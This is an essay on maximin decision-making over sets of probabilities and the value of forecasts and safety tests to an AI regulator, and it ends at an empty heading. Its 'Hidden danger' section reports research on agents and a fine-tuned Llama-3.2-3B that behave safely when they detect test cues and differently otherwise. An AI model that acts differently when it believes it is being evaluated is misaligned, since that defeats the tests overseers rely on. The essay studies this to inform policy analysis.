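# Worst-case priors and the value of forecasting under maximin AI policy

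## Sets of probabilities, the maximin rule and the value of a forecast

Regulators of advanced AI must decide whether developers may release systems that could do catastrophic harm. That decision depends partly on how probable the harm is, which nobody knows well. For someone who can settle on one probability, the standard method in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Economists and statisticians have also developed methods for someone who can only settle on a range of probabilities. A decision-maker who follows maximin, which is among the most cautious of these methods, finds each option's lowest expected value across the range and chooses the option for which that value is highest.

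The maximin rule is appealing where a mistake could be irreversible, but forecasts and safety tests may make little or no difference to what a regulator who follows it does. Whatever the results, the regulator's choice can still depend on the most pessimistic probability in the range. Some critics conclude that regulators should drop the rule. Its defenders answer that developers should have to show that their systems are safe. Other writers would keep the rule but change the range or the way evidence alters it. Still others want regulators to minimise regret, meaning the shortfall from the best available option.

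### Why a regulator might hold a set of probabilities

Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, summarised the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median is fairly stable across wordings of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports about 5% for several wordings and 10% for one. But a stable median gives no reason to think that the researchers who answered 0% or 70% had misread the evidence. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered around 10%. Their agreement does little to narrow the range,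 because their answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls.

Some people with long experience of the field sit well towards the pessimistic end. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, adds "I'm not claiming precision" and expects the underlying disputes to stay open until it is too late to change course. Estimates also depend on what the forecaster assumes about the pace of progress. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, run in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. (A catastrophe there means the death of more than a tenth of the world's people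 within five years, so the figures are not strictly comparable with those for extinction.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) collects reasons for a regulator not to average all this into one number. One is that an average can misrepresent the people whose views went into it. Suppose two advisers both think that two safeguards fail independently. The first adviser gives each failure a probability of 1/3, and the second gives each 2/3. Averaging their views gives a probability of 1/2 for each failure and 5/18 for both together, which is more than the 1/4 that independence requires. The average therefore implies a link between the failures that both advisers reject.

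Another reason is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. If a coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, the sensible probability of heads is 50%. For a coin that nobody has tossed, 50% is also the natural answer, but only because nothing favours either side. The evidence about AI is closer to the second case, and in one respect worse. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with drug regulation, where doctors know what liver damage looks like and the open question is how often a new drug causes it. The paper argues that many of the possible harms from frontier AI have never happened and nobody has thought of them, so analysts cannot even list the events that need probabilities.

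The regulator can instead hold a credal set, which is the set of all priors compatible with what is known. A prior is a probability assignment held before the evidence in question arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one complete probabilistic opinion. Using a credal set does not fully resolve the difficulty that Carpenter and colleagues raise, because each committee member still needs some description of what might go wrong. A broad category such as "dangerous" avoids this only by leaving out the details.

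Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference in evidence between the two coins shows up in how much each probability changes after another toss. The probability for the well-tested coin will barely move, while the probability for the untested coin will move a good deal. This seems right as an account of learning, but it does not explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the tested coin today, when both probabilities are 50%. That gap matters here because maximin is about the choice a regulator makes today.

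### How maximin works

In this example, a regulator can either permit or restrict a frontier system, one at the leading edge of capability. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, so the choice is realistic. The payoffs below are invented and in arbitrary units.

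| | System is harmless | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | +10 | −100 |
| Restrict | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, permission has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. Restriction is always worth 0, so permission is the better option only when p is below 1/11, about 9.1%. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, this threshold would fall to just under 1%.

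Let the regulator's credal set contain every probability of danger from 0.01 to 0.5. Its most pessimistic prior, p-max, is then 0.5, which happens to be near Irving's figure. Permission is worth 8.9 under the prior of 0.01 and −45 under the prior of 0.5. One cautious rule, which *Objective and Subjective Rationality* presents alongside maximin, is to prefer an option only if it does at least as well as the other under every prior. Neither option passes this test here, but the regulator still has to choose. Maximin compares the worst expected value of each option, which is −45 for permission and 0 for restriction, so the regulator restricts.

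The rule also goes by the names Gamma-maximin and maxmin expected utility. Its standard foundation is a theorem that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proved about people's preferences. Most of their conditions are ordinary ones, for example that the person can rank all the options consistently and never prefers an option that is worse whatever happens. Two are more distinctive:

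- *Certainty independence*: combining two options, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome does not change which of the two the person prefers.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: a person who is indifferent between two options regards a mixture of them as at least as good as either, because mixing can hedge.

A person meets all the conditions exactly when there is some set of priors C such that they rank each option f by

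min over p in C of E_p[u(f)],

the lowest expected utility of f under any prior in C. In the theorem, Gilboa and Schmeidler recover the set from the person's choices. A regulator who starts at the other end, by drawing up a set from expert opinion and then applying the rule to it, needs a separate argument for ranking options by the worst member of that particular set.

The maximin rule can explain choices that no single probability distribution can. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". The first preference requires blue to be less probable than red, and the second requires it to be more probable. Someone who uses maximin over all the possible mixtures can hold both preferences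 consistently, because they judge each bet by its lowest possible probability of winning. That probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". How much these choices prove is disputed, because some experiments find the pattern less common than its fame suggests, and some economists attribute it to people's habit of suspecting whoever offers the bet.

*Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) gives an example with a stranger result. A coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, and a player chooses among six bets. One pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its expected value could be as low as 2.28. Another pays 2.35 either way. The other four have lower worst-case expected values, so a maximin player takes the sure 2.35. Yet at every probability between 28% and 70%, at least one other bet has a higher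 expected value. The regulator's case is less odd, since restriction is the best option for every prior above 1/11.

Troffaes also describes the rule as a game against nature, in which nature picks the probability that hurts the player most. Nature has no motive to do this, so the game is more useful for explaining the calculation than for justifying the rule. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, offers a more practical justification. The rule suits a payer or regulator who wants protection against unsupported optimism and so requires a conclusion that holds under every prior the evidence still allows. Iskandar warns that the rule can be very conservative when the set of priors is broad or has extreme members. Both conditions hold in AI policy, where regulators want such protection and the set of priors is broad or has extreme members.

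### How evidence changes a set

The regulator can now use evidence from a forecast or a test, each of which returns either "clear" or "alarm". Forecast A returns "clear" for 90% of harmless systems and 10% of dangerous ones. Test B returns "clear" for 90% of harmless systems and 5% of dangerous ones. These error rates are assumptions, and generous ones, because nobody can measure how accurately a forecast predicts a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. The example also assumes that the error rates are the same for every probability distribution in the credal set, and that the distributions differ only in the prior probability of danger.

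A person with one prior learns from a verdict by conditioning, which means replacing the probability of danger with the probability of danger given that verdict. The calculation is easiest in odds, and a prior of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19 that the system is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. A clear verdict from forecast A is nine times more probable if the system is harmless (90% against 10%), so it divides the odds of danger by nine. The odds become 1 to 171, and the probability of danger falls from 5% to about 0.6%. An alarm is nine times more probable if the system is dangerous, so it raises the probability from 5% to about 32%. A clear verdict from test B has a likelihood ratio of 18, so it lowers the probability from 5% to about 0.3%.

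The usual way to update a credal set is prior by prior: condition every member on the evidence and drop only those that gave it a probability of zero. This set has none. After a clear verdict from forecast A, the set, which ran from 1% to 50%, runs from about 0.1% to 10%. After an alarm instead, it runs from about 8% to 90%. Each member's odds change by the same factor, so the most pessimistic member before the verdict is still the most pessimistic after it.

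### What a forecast is worth to someone with one prior

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker does, judged by their own decision rule, when they can act on the information. For someone with a single prior who maximises expected value, it is the expected value of deciding after seeing the information minus the expected value of deciding without it.

Without a forecast, a regulator with a prior of 0.05 permits the system, for an expected value of 4.5. With forecast A, the regulator does best to permit after a clear verdict and restrict after an alarm. Harmless systems that come back clear contribute 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.55, and dangerous systems that come back clear subtract 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5, for a total of 8.05. The forecast is therefore worth 3.55. Restricting after an alarm avoids an expected loss of 4.5 from dangerous systems and gives up 0.95 in benefits from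 harmless systems that were wrongly flagged. Test B would be worth 3.8 to the same regulator, and certain knowledge of whether the system is dangerous would be worth 5.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that for such a person free information never has a negative expected value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof and traces forerunners in the work of Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. Write f(j, k) for what option j contributes to expected value in the cases where the evidence turns out to be k. Someone who decides without looking has to pick one option for all the results together, and gets the largest of the totals. Someone who looks first can pick the best option for each result separately. The second sum can never be smaller:

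Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k).

In the example, permission contributes 8.05 in the cases where forecast A is clear and −3.55 in the cases where it raises an alarm. Restriction contributes 0 in both. Permitting in both cases gives 8.05 − 3.55 = 4.5, while permitting only when the forecast is clear gives 8.05 + 0 = 8.05.

The two sides are equal when the same option is best whatever the evidence turns out to be, which can happen even when the evidence looks useful. For a regulator whose prior is 0.01, an alarm from forecast A raises the probability of danger only to 8.3%, still under the threshold of 1/11. This regulator would permit the system with or without the alarm, so the forecast is worth nothing. It is worth most, about 7.3, to a regulator whose prior is exactly 1/11 and who is therefore indifferent between the options.

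Good's result depends on several assumptions, and Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the general claim is false without them. Skyrms lists the main ones in *The Value of Knowledge*. The decision-maker must be sure that they will condition on the result and then choose the best option in light of it. Making the observation must also not change what is being observed. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. A safety test that developers train their systems to pass would break the same condition, because the training would change the systems the test was meant to sort.

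The proof also uses the same prior to weigh the possible results and to choose among the options. Iskandar points out that with a set of priors, there are two different calculations. The first finds the ordinary value of information under each prior, which for forecast A ranges from zero to about 7.3. The second fixes the decision-maker's rule and finds how much the information improves the result by that rule's own measure. Only the second gives the value of the information to someone who follows the rule, and its answer can fall outside the range from the first. For the regulator who applies maximin to the set from 0.01 to 0.5, forecast A is worth nothing.

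## Why a forecast can be worth nothing to a maximin regulator

### Comparing plans

A regulator who will see a forecast before deciding can choose a plan, which fixes in advance what to do after each verdict. Forecast A has two verdicts and the regulator has two options, so there are four plans: always permit, always restrict, permit only after a clear verdict, or permit only after an alarm.

Iskandar uses plans of this kind to define the value of information under a stated rule. For maximin the definition is

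max_δ min over p in C of E_p[u(δ(Z))] − max_a min over p in C of E_p[u(a)],

where Z is the verdict, δ is a plan that assigns an option to each verdict, a is a single option and C is the credal set. The first term is the best worst-case value the regulator can secure with the forecast, and the second term is the best without it. Some plans ignore the forecast, so the first term is never smaller than the second. Iskandar proves on these grounds that information never has a negative value under maximin for someone who can commit in advance to disregarding it.

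The plan to permit only after a clear verdict looks the most promising. Under a prior p it is worth (1 − p) × 0.9 × 10 − p × 0.1 × 100, or 9 − 19p. The same arithmetic gives the value of every plan at the two ends of the set:

| Plan with forecast A | Value under prior p | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always permit | 10 − 110p | 8.9 | −45 |
| Permit only if clear | 9 − 19p | 8.81 | −0.5 |
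| Permit only if alarm | 1 − 91p | 0.09 | −44.5 |
| Always restrict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the forecast raises the worst-case value of permission from −45 to −0.5, but the regulator can get 0 by restricting. The best worst-case value is therefore 0 with or without the forecast, so the forecast is worth nothing to the regulator. Permitting after a clear verdict beats restricting under every prior below 9/19 (about 47%), which covers most of the credal set, but the priors between 47% and 50% determine the maximin choice.

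Test B misses 5% of dangerous systems instead of 10%. Permitting only when test B is clear has a value of 9 − 14p, which is 2 under the prior of 0.5. The regulator would adopt that plan, so test B is worth 2.

### How strong a test has to be

The difference between A and B comes from a general condition. Write b for the benefit of permitting a harmless system and L for the loss from permitting a dangerous one. Let h be the share of harmless systems that a test clears, and d the share of dangerous systems that it clears. Permitting only after a clear verdict is worth

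(1 − p)hb − pdL.

This falls as p rises, so its lowest value over the set is its value at p-max. There it beats restriction only if

h/d > (L/b) × p-max/(1 − p-max).

The left side is the likelihood ratio of a clear verdict. The right side is the loss divided by the benefit, multiplied by the odds of danger under the most pessimistic prior. In the example the loss is ten times the benefit, which gives these results:

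| p-max | Likelihood ratio needed | Value of forecast A (ratio 9) | Value of test B (ratio 18) | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | none is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To reach a ratio of 990, a test that clears 90% of harmless systems could clear no more than about one in 1,100 dangerous ones. To show that with 95% confidence, a developer would have to run the test on roughly 3,300 systems already known to be dangerous, and the test would have to flag every one. The required ratio also depends on the loss the regulator assigns to a catastrophe. If that loss were 1,000 instead of 100, every ratio in the table would be ten times higher.

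Gradual improvements in a test can look pointless under this condition. Suppose p-max is 0.5 and the test always clears 90% of harmless systems. If it also clears 90% of dangerous systems, a miss rate of 90%, it cannot tell the two apart. Cutting the miss rate from 90% to 10% adds nothing to the test's value for this regulator. Cutting it from 10% to 5% adds 2, and cutting it from 5% to zero adds another 2.5. The same effect can occur without maximin. Forecast A was also worth nothing to the regulator with a single prior of 0.01, because an alarm could not move that prior past the threshold. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) traces the general point to work by Radner and Stiglitz in 1984. A maximin regulator who restricts judges tests by the prior deepest inside the range where restriction is best.

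In this example, the regulator chooses as if maximising expected value with the single prior p-max. No plan has a higher value under a more pessimistic prior, so every plan has its worst case at p-max. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, prove a general version of this result. In their version of the game against nature, the opponent picks a distribution before the decision-maker observes anything. The plan with the best worst-case result is then also the best plan against one distribution, which is either a member of the set or a weighted average of members.

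So a person who sincerely put the probability of danger at 50% would also pay nothing for forecast A. Sadler (2012), in *Minimax and the Value of Information*, similarly points out that decision-makers with a single prior would never pay for some relevant experiments. The maximin regulator, however, considers many probabilities possible but plans as if 50% were the only one. The statistician Leonard Savage thought a related willingness to ignore evidence was reason enough to reject such worst-case rules.

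### The ceiling

No test could do better than to identify every system correctly. The regulator would then permit the harmless systems and restrict the dangerous ones, which is worth (1 − p)b under a prior p. Since permitting a dangerous system never brings a gain, no plan can be worth more than this. And since the regulator already restricts, and restriction is worth 0, no information of any kind can be worth more than

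(1 − p-max) × b.

The last column of the table above shows this ceiling, which is 5 when p-max is 0.5 and 0.1 when p-max is 0.99. Iskandar's formula for perfect information under maximin gives the same figures.

Because the ceiling is a share of the benefit, even a low ceiling can allow a large research budget. If permitting a harmless system were worth $10 billion, a regulator whose p-max was 0.99 would pay up to $100 million for certainty. But the regulator would pay nothing for a test with a likelihood ratio below 990, and every forecast and test that people can produce may be below that threshold.

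When p-max is 1, the ceiling is zero. A prior of 1 is dogmatic, so conditioning cannot move it. To someone certain that a system is dangerous, a verdict that clears it can only be a mistake. One such prior in the set makes every forecast worthless, even if all the others put the probability of danger at 1%. The ceiling is also zero if the set contains priors arbitrarily close to 1 but not 1 itself. Sadler notes that under the worst-case rule Savage criticised, no experiment has any value in some cases, and a credal set that reaches or approaches 1 is one such case.

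With perfect information, the regulator can plan to permit exactly the harmless systems. This plan is better than restriction under every prior below 1 and equally good under a prior of 1. But under maximin, the regulator compares only the worst cases, which are both 0, and so has no reason to prefer the better plan.

### Value before the result and response after it

A forecast that is worth little in advance can still change the regulator's decision once the result is in. Suppose the credal set runs from 0.01 to 0.99 and the regulator receives four clear verdicts from forecasts as accurate as A. Suppose also that the forecasts are independent, so that for a system of a given kind, an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. Each clear verdict divides the odds of danger by nine, so four divide them by 6,561. The highest probability of danger in the set falls from 99% to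 about 1.5%, well below the threshold of 1/11, and the regulator permits the system. After only three clear verdicts, that probability would be about 12%, and the regulator would restrict the system.

Yet before the results arrive, the four forecasts are worth only about 0.06. The regulator's only useful plan is to permit the system if all four are clear. Under the prior of 0.99, harmless systems that pass all four contribute 0.01 × 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 0.066, and dangerous ones subtract 0.99 × 0.1⁴ × 100, or about 0.010. The total is small because four clear verdicts have a probability of only about 0.7% under this prior, compared with about 65% under the prior of 0.01. Adding more forecasts doesn't help much. With six, the regulator would do best to permit after at least five clear verdicts, and the forecasts would be worth about 0.08, still under the ceiling of 0.1.

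A regulator in this position would refuse to pay 0.1 for the forecasts, but would act on them if somebody else had paid and the results were good. "Worth nothing to the regulator" therefore means that the regulator would give up nothing to get a forecast, even though good results could change its decision.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show the same gap between the value of information in advance and its result, using a single prior. A fair coin toss determines whether a marble comes from an urn of black marbles or an urn of white ones. A bet on black gains 3 if it wins and loses 1 if it fails, so taking the bet blind has an expected value of 1. Finding out first which urn will be used raises the expected value to 1.5. Half the time, though, the person learns that the marble will be white, declines the bet and gets 0. In the regulator's case, the forecast's value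 in advance is low because a very favourable result is so improbable under the prior used to calculate that value.

In this example, the regulator's advance plan and later choice agree because the prior in the credal set that is most pessimistic before a verdict is still the most pessimistic after it. Grünwald and Halpern show that the plan and the choice can conflict with other credal sets.

After the four clear verdicts, the hypothesis that the system is dangerous is close to refuted, since it is now improbable under every prior in the set. But the verdicts have not removed any priors, because prior-by-prior updating drops only those that had ruled the evidence out. The prior that began at 99% is still in the set, now at 1.5%. Even a result that no dangerous system could have produced would lower it to 0% without removing it. That result would remove a dogmatic prior of 1, because such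 a prior had ruled the result out.

Ruling out extreme pessimism can therefore mean two things. The evidence can be strong enough that even someone who began as a pessimist now considers danger improbable. Or the regulator can discard the pessimistic prior as a bad starting point, which requires a different updating rule, such as one that drops priors that predicted the evidence badly. The difference matters when the next system arrives, because a regulator who draws up a new credal set from the same range of expert opinion will start again at 99%, however well the last system did.

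### Hidden danger

The four verdicts were persuasive because the example assumed that dangerous systems usually fail tests. A pessimist may deny this and propose hidden danger, the hypothesis that a system is dangerous but passes tests as often as a harmless one. The likelihood ratio between harmlessness and hidden danger is then 1 for a clear verdict, so even a thousand clear verdicts would not change their relative odds.

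Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives a formal counterpart to this idea in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. In one example, an agent must cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails mark the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in ordinary use they are present only half the time. An agent could take the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. It would behave like a safe agent in the tests, and more tests with guardrails would not reveal the difference.

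The theorem behind the illustration has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The system's behaviour can depend on cues that are correlated with being tested.
- The possible systems include two that behave identically in the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

So no test of behaviour within those situations can tell the two systems apart. The proof is short and relies mostly on the third assumption. The theorem does not show how probable such systems are. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. This shows that such a model can exist, but because it was built for the purpose, it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces one. Santos-Grueiro further proves that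 the gap between tested and ordinary behaviour must shrink as the cues that distinguish a test disappear.

Even a modest probability of hidden danger can make tests worthless to a maximin regulator. Let s be the share of the total probability of danger that a prior assigns to hidden danger. Any pattern of test results is at least s times as probable if the system is dangerous as if it is harmless. So the likelihood ratio in favour of harmlessness cannot exceed 1/s, however many tests the developer runs. If a fifth of the danger is hidden, the limit is 5, and tests can lower a 50% prior probability of danger only to about 17%, which is still above the threshold for permission. With p-max at 0.5, the regulator needs a ratio above 10, so tests can have value only if less than a tenth of the danger is hidden. With p-max at 0.99, the hidden share must be below about 0.1%.

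A test's published error rate may not reveal the problem. Suppose that one dangerous system in nine is hidden and passes 90% of the time, while the other eight always fail. Dangerous systems then pass 10% of the time overall, as they do with forecast A, and one clear verdict has a likelihood ratio of 9. But four clear verdicts also have a ratio of 9, instead of 9⁴ = 6,561, because every dangerous system that passes the first test is hidden. The prior of 99% falls only to about 92%. Whether repeated testing can persuade this regulator therefore depends on both how often and why the test misses dangerous systems.

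With hidden danger included, there are also three possible states of the world: harmless, detectably dangerous and dangerous in a hidden way. In *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, Parmigiani (1992) studied problems with two final options, like permitting and restricting, and proved that for any payoff table with at least three states, there is some experiment for which the worst-case rule is "ultrapessimistic". This is Savage's word for a rule that can lead people to ignore even extensive information. A test that catches all the detectable danger and none of the hidden danger is a natural candidate for such an experiment.

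### What the result depends on

The zero values and the ceiling both depend on the assumption that restriction is worth 0 under every prior. If restriction could also turn out badly, the regulator would have no guaranteed 0 to fall back on, and information could be worth much more. Iskandar's worked example compares two ways of managing the side effects of chemotherapy, and the results of both vary across the set of priors. In that example, perfect information is worth about £189 per patient to a maximin payer.

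The calculations also assume that the regulator knows the error rates, and uncertainty about them lowers the forecast's value. If test B's miss rate could be anything from 5% to 15%, a maximin regulator would combine the most pessimistic prior with the 15% rate, and the test would be worth nothing. When p-max is 0.5, the same is true for any credal set that allows a miss rate of 9% or more. Grünwald and Halpern describe an extreme case in which someone must predict a quantity that equals 1 with probability 2/3. They can first observe a second quantity, but its connection with the first could be anything. The best worst-case plan, made in advance, is to predict 1 and ignore the observation. Forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe are probably closer to this case than to forecast A.

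Finally, the regulator in the example has only two options. Suppose it could also allow a limited release, with half the benefit of full permission, 5, and a tenth of the loss, 10. Under the prior of 0.5, a limited release without a forecast is worth −2.5, so the regulator still restricts. But allowing a limited release only after a clear verdict from forecast A is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 10, or 1.75. The forecast, which was worth nothing before, now has value under the same rule and credal set because the loss is only twice the benefit, which lowers the likelihood ratio needed from 10 to 2.

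## The view that maximin should be rejected because it ignores evidence

Leonard Savage, the best-known critic to reject maximin for ignoring evidence, attacked an older and more extreme form of the rule, which uses no probabilities and ranks each option by its worst possible outcome. Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, quotes a 1951 passage in which Savage called this rule "ultra-pessimistic". Savage complained that in some cases "no amount of relevant experimentation" would stop a person who followed it from acting as if they knew nothing.

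### Savage's ladder

The complaint is based on an example in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Someone about to use a ladder realizes that it may be dangerously defective. They can use it anyway, or throw it away and buy a new one.

| | Ladder is sound | Ladder is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Use it | +1 | −10 |
| Replace it | −1 | −1 |

The worst outcome is −10 for using the ladder and −1 for replacing it, so an owner who follows maximin replaces it. Suppose the owner can first test the ladder for free and use it only if it passes. If the test has any chance of passing a defective ladder, this plan has an expected value below −1 when the ladder is defective. Replacement guarantees −1, so the owner throws the ladder away whatever the tests show. Savage called the rule "utterly untenable" for statistics.

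The objection is strongest when the test is very good. Suppose a test passes every sound ladder and only one defective ladder in a million. Following it gives +1 if the ladder is sound and an expected −1.000009 if it is defective. Under maximin, the owner should ignore the test, which avoids an expected loss of 0.000009 if the ladder is defective but gives up a gain of 2 if it is sound. If the test never passed a defective ladder, following it and ignoring it would tie in the worst case. Savage also endorses the principle that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every case and better in some, which would break the tie in favour of following the test. But that principle doesn't apply to a test that makes one error in a million, because following it is slightly worse than ignoring it when the ladder is defective.

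### Trials that cannot change the decision

Economists who study how governments should use experimental results have found the same problem. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, examined how a planner might use a randomised experiment to choose treatments. In a simple case from Manski's lectures, the planner knows the success rate of an existing treatment, a, but not the success rate of a new one, b. The planner can run a trial of the new treatment and fix in advance which results would lead to its adoption. The expected success rate under such a plan is

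a + (b − a) × (expected share of patients who get the new treatment).

If b might be slightly lower than a, any plan that could lead to adopting the new treatment risks choosing the worse one, while never adopting it guarantees a. The maximin planner therefore keeps the existing treatment, no matter how large the trial is or how good its results are.

Suppose the existing treatment cures half of all patients, and the planner considers a plan to adopt the new one only if all ten patients in a trial recover. Maximin rejects this plan, even though at worst it lowers the expected number of recoveries by fewer than 2 per 100,000 patients, and it raises that number by about 27 per 100 if b, the new treatment's true cure rate, is 95%.

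Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2024), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a more general result. They study a policymaker who must decide whether to replace the status quo with a new policy, using data that might not settle the question even in unlimited quantity. One example is a country that has only the results of the same policy in other countries. Write W(0, θ) for welfare under the status quo when the state of the world is θ, and U(θ) for the gain from switching to the new policy. Keeping the status quo whatever the data show is a maximin plan if there are states in which switching brings no gain and

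min over all θ of W(0, θ) = min over θ with U(θ) ≤ 0 of W(0, θ).

In words, the status quo's worst outcome in the states where it is the right choice must be as bad as its worst outcome across all states. The proof is short. No plan can do better than the status quo in the states where the status quo is the right choice, so no plan's worst case can be higher than the right-hand side. Keeping the status quo everywhere has a worst case equal to the left-hand side. If the two sides are equal, no plan has a better worst case than keeping the status quo everywhere.

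The condition holds when the value of the status quo is known, as in Manski's trial. It also holds for the regulator in the earlier example, because restriction is always worth 0. It would fail if restricting a harmless system were worth −20, say because patients went without a treatment that the system would have discovered. Restriction would then have its worst outcome in the state where permission is better. Forecast A would be worth 10 even to a regulator who considered only worst outcomes, because permitting after a clear verdict has a worst expected value of −10, compared with −20 for restriction and −100 for permission.

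Montiel Olea and colleagues expect maximin to disregard data whenever some possible state is "uniformly awful", meaning bad under every option. AI policy may well involve such a state, such as one in which developers abroad cause a catastrophe whatever this regulator does. If that is the worst possible outcome, every plan has the same worst case, so maximin gives the regulator no reason to prefer a plan that uses evidence.

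### Small chances of disaster

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) raised a different objection to maximin, that it leads to absurd decisions. He was replying to the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people would use maximin to choose the principles of a just society if they did not know their own place in it. In Harsanyi's example, someone in New York can choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the person should stay in New York however small the chance of a crash, and the same reasoning would rule out almost any journey.

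This objection is decisive against a rule that ignores probabilities, but much weaker against maximin over a credal set. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 10, the New York job 0 and death −1,000,000. If every prior in the set puts the probability of a crash between one in 20 million and one in a million, the Chicago job is worth at least about 9 under all of them, so a maximin decision-maker takes it. The chance of a crash determines the choice only if some prior in the set makes it much higher. Accident records rule out such priors for air travel, but there are no comparable records for AI catastrophe.

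### Expected value with explicit probabilities

Critics of maximin generally want decision-makers to state explicit probabilities and maximise expected value. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory*, argues that nobody making serious policy decisions can reasonably avoid this. He derives the method from basic axioms of probability and two principles of rational choice. One is the sure-thing principle, under which an option is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good however an uncertain event turns out. Anyone who accepts these premises has to give up maximin even when no evidence is available, so this argument is independent of Savage's.

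Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, applies the expected-value approach to government. The essay, published by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes amending Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on analysing proposed regulations. Agencies would quantify the costs and benefits of policies that affect catastrophic risks, including risks from AI. Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle, which calls for aggressive action against extreme threats even when nobody knows their probability, partly because it often gives no clear guidance. This objection is similar to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that precautions carry risks of their own.

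Phillips-Robins also denies that uncertainty can be too deep for probabilities and argues, following Milton Friedman, that people act as if they had probabilities because they cannot avoid choosing. Commuters may say that nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the subway, which they would not do unless they thought an attack very unlikely. Regulators cannot avoid choosing either, since doing nothing is also a choice.

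Regulators have to choose, but this doesn't show that they need a single probability. A commuter's decision shows only that they act as if the probability is below some threshold. Similarly, a maximin regulator who restricts a system acts as if the probability of danger is above 1/11. The argument counts against maximin only if a person should base all their decisions on the same probability, and people who make Ellsberg's choices reject that claim.

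The practical case for explicit probabilities is stronger. Suppose a regulator gives equal weight to every probability of danger between 0.01 and 0.5, which is equivalent to using the average, 0.255. Without a forecast, permission is worth about −18, so this regulator restricts, just as the maximin regulator does. But permitting after a clear verdict from forecast A is worth about 4.2, so the forecast is worth that much to this regulator and nothing to the maximin regulator. Equal weights are arbitrary, but the forecast would have some value for any average probability between about 0.011 and 0.47. People who disagree considerably about the risk could therefore still agree to fund the forecast.

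Extreme outcomes can also dominate expected-value calculations. If the loss from permitting a dangerous system were 10 million instead of 100, a one-in-a-million chance of danger would be enough for the regulator to restrict the system. Harsanyi's complaint about tiny chances of disaster would then apply to expected value, the method he prefers. Phillips-Robins accepts that such calculations are fragile when they rest on very small probabilities of enormous losses, and would require agencies to give a rigorous explanation in words alongside the numbers.

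The Circular that Phillips-Robins proposed to amend dates from 2003 and is in force again. OMB, the budget office, replaced it in November 2023, then reinstated it and rescinded the new version in a memorandum of 12 February 2025. The White House list of memoranda shows no further change to it up to late June 2026. Cost-benefit analysis is still required. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) quotes two analysts who describe it as a current requirement and want an exemption for tax rules.

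### Is the rule or the set to blame?

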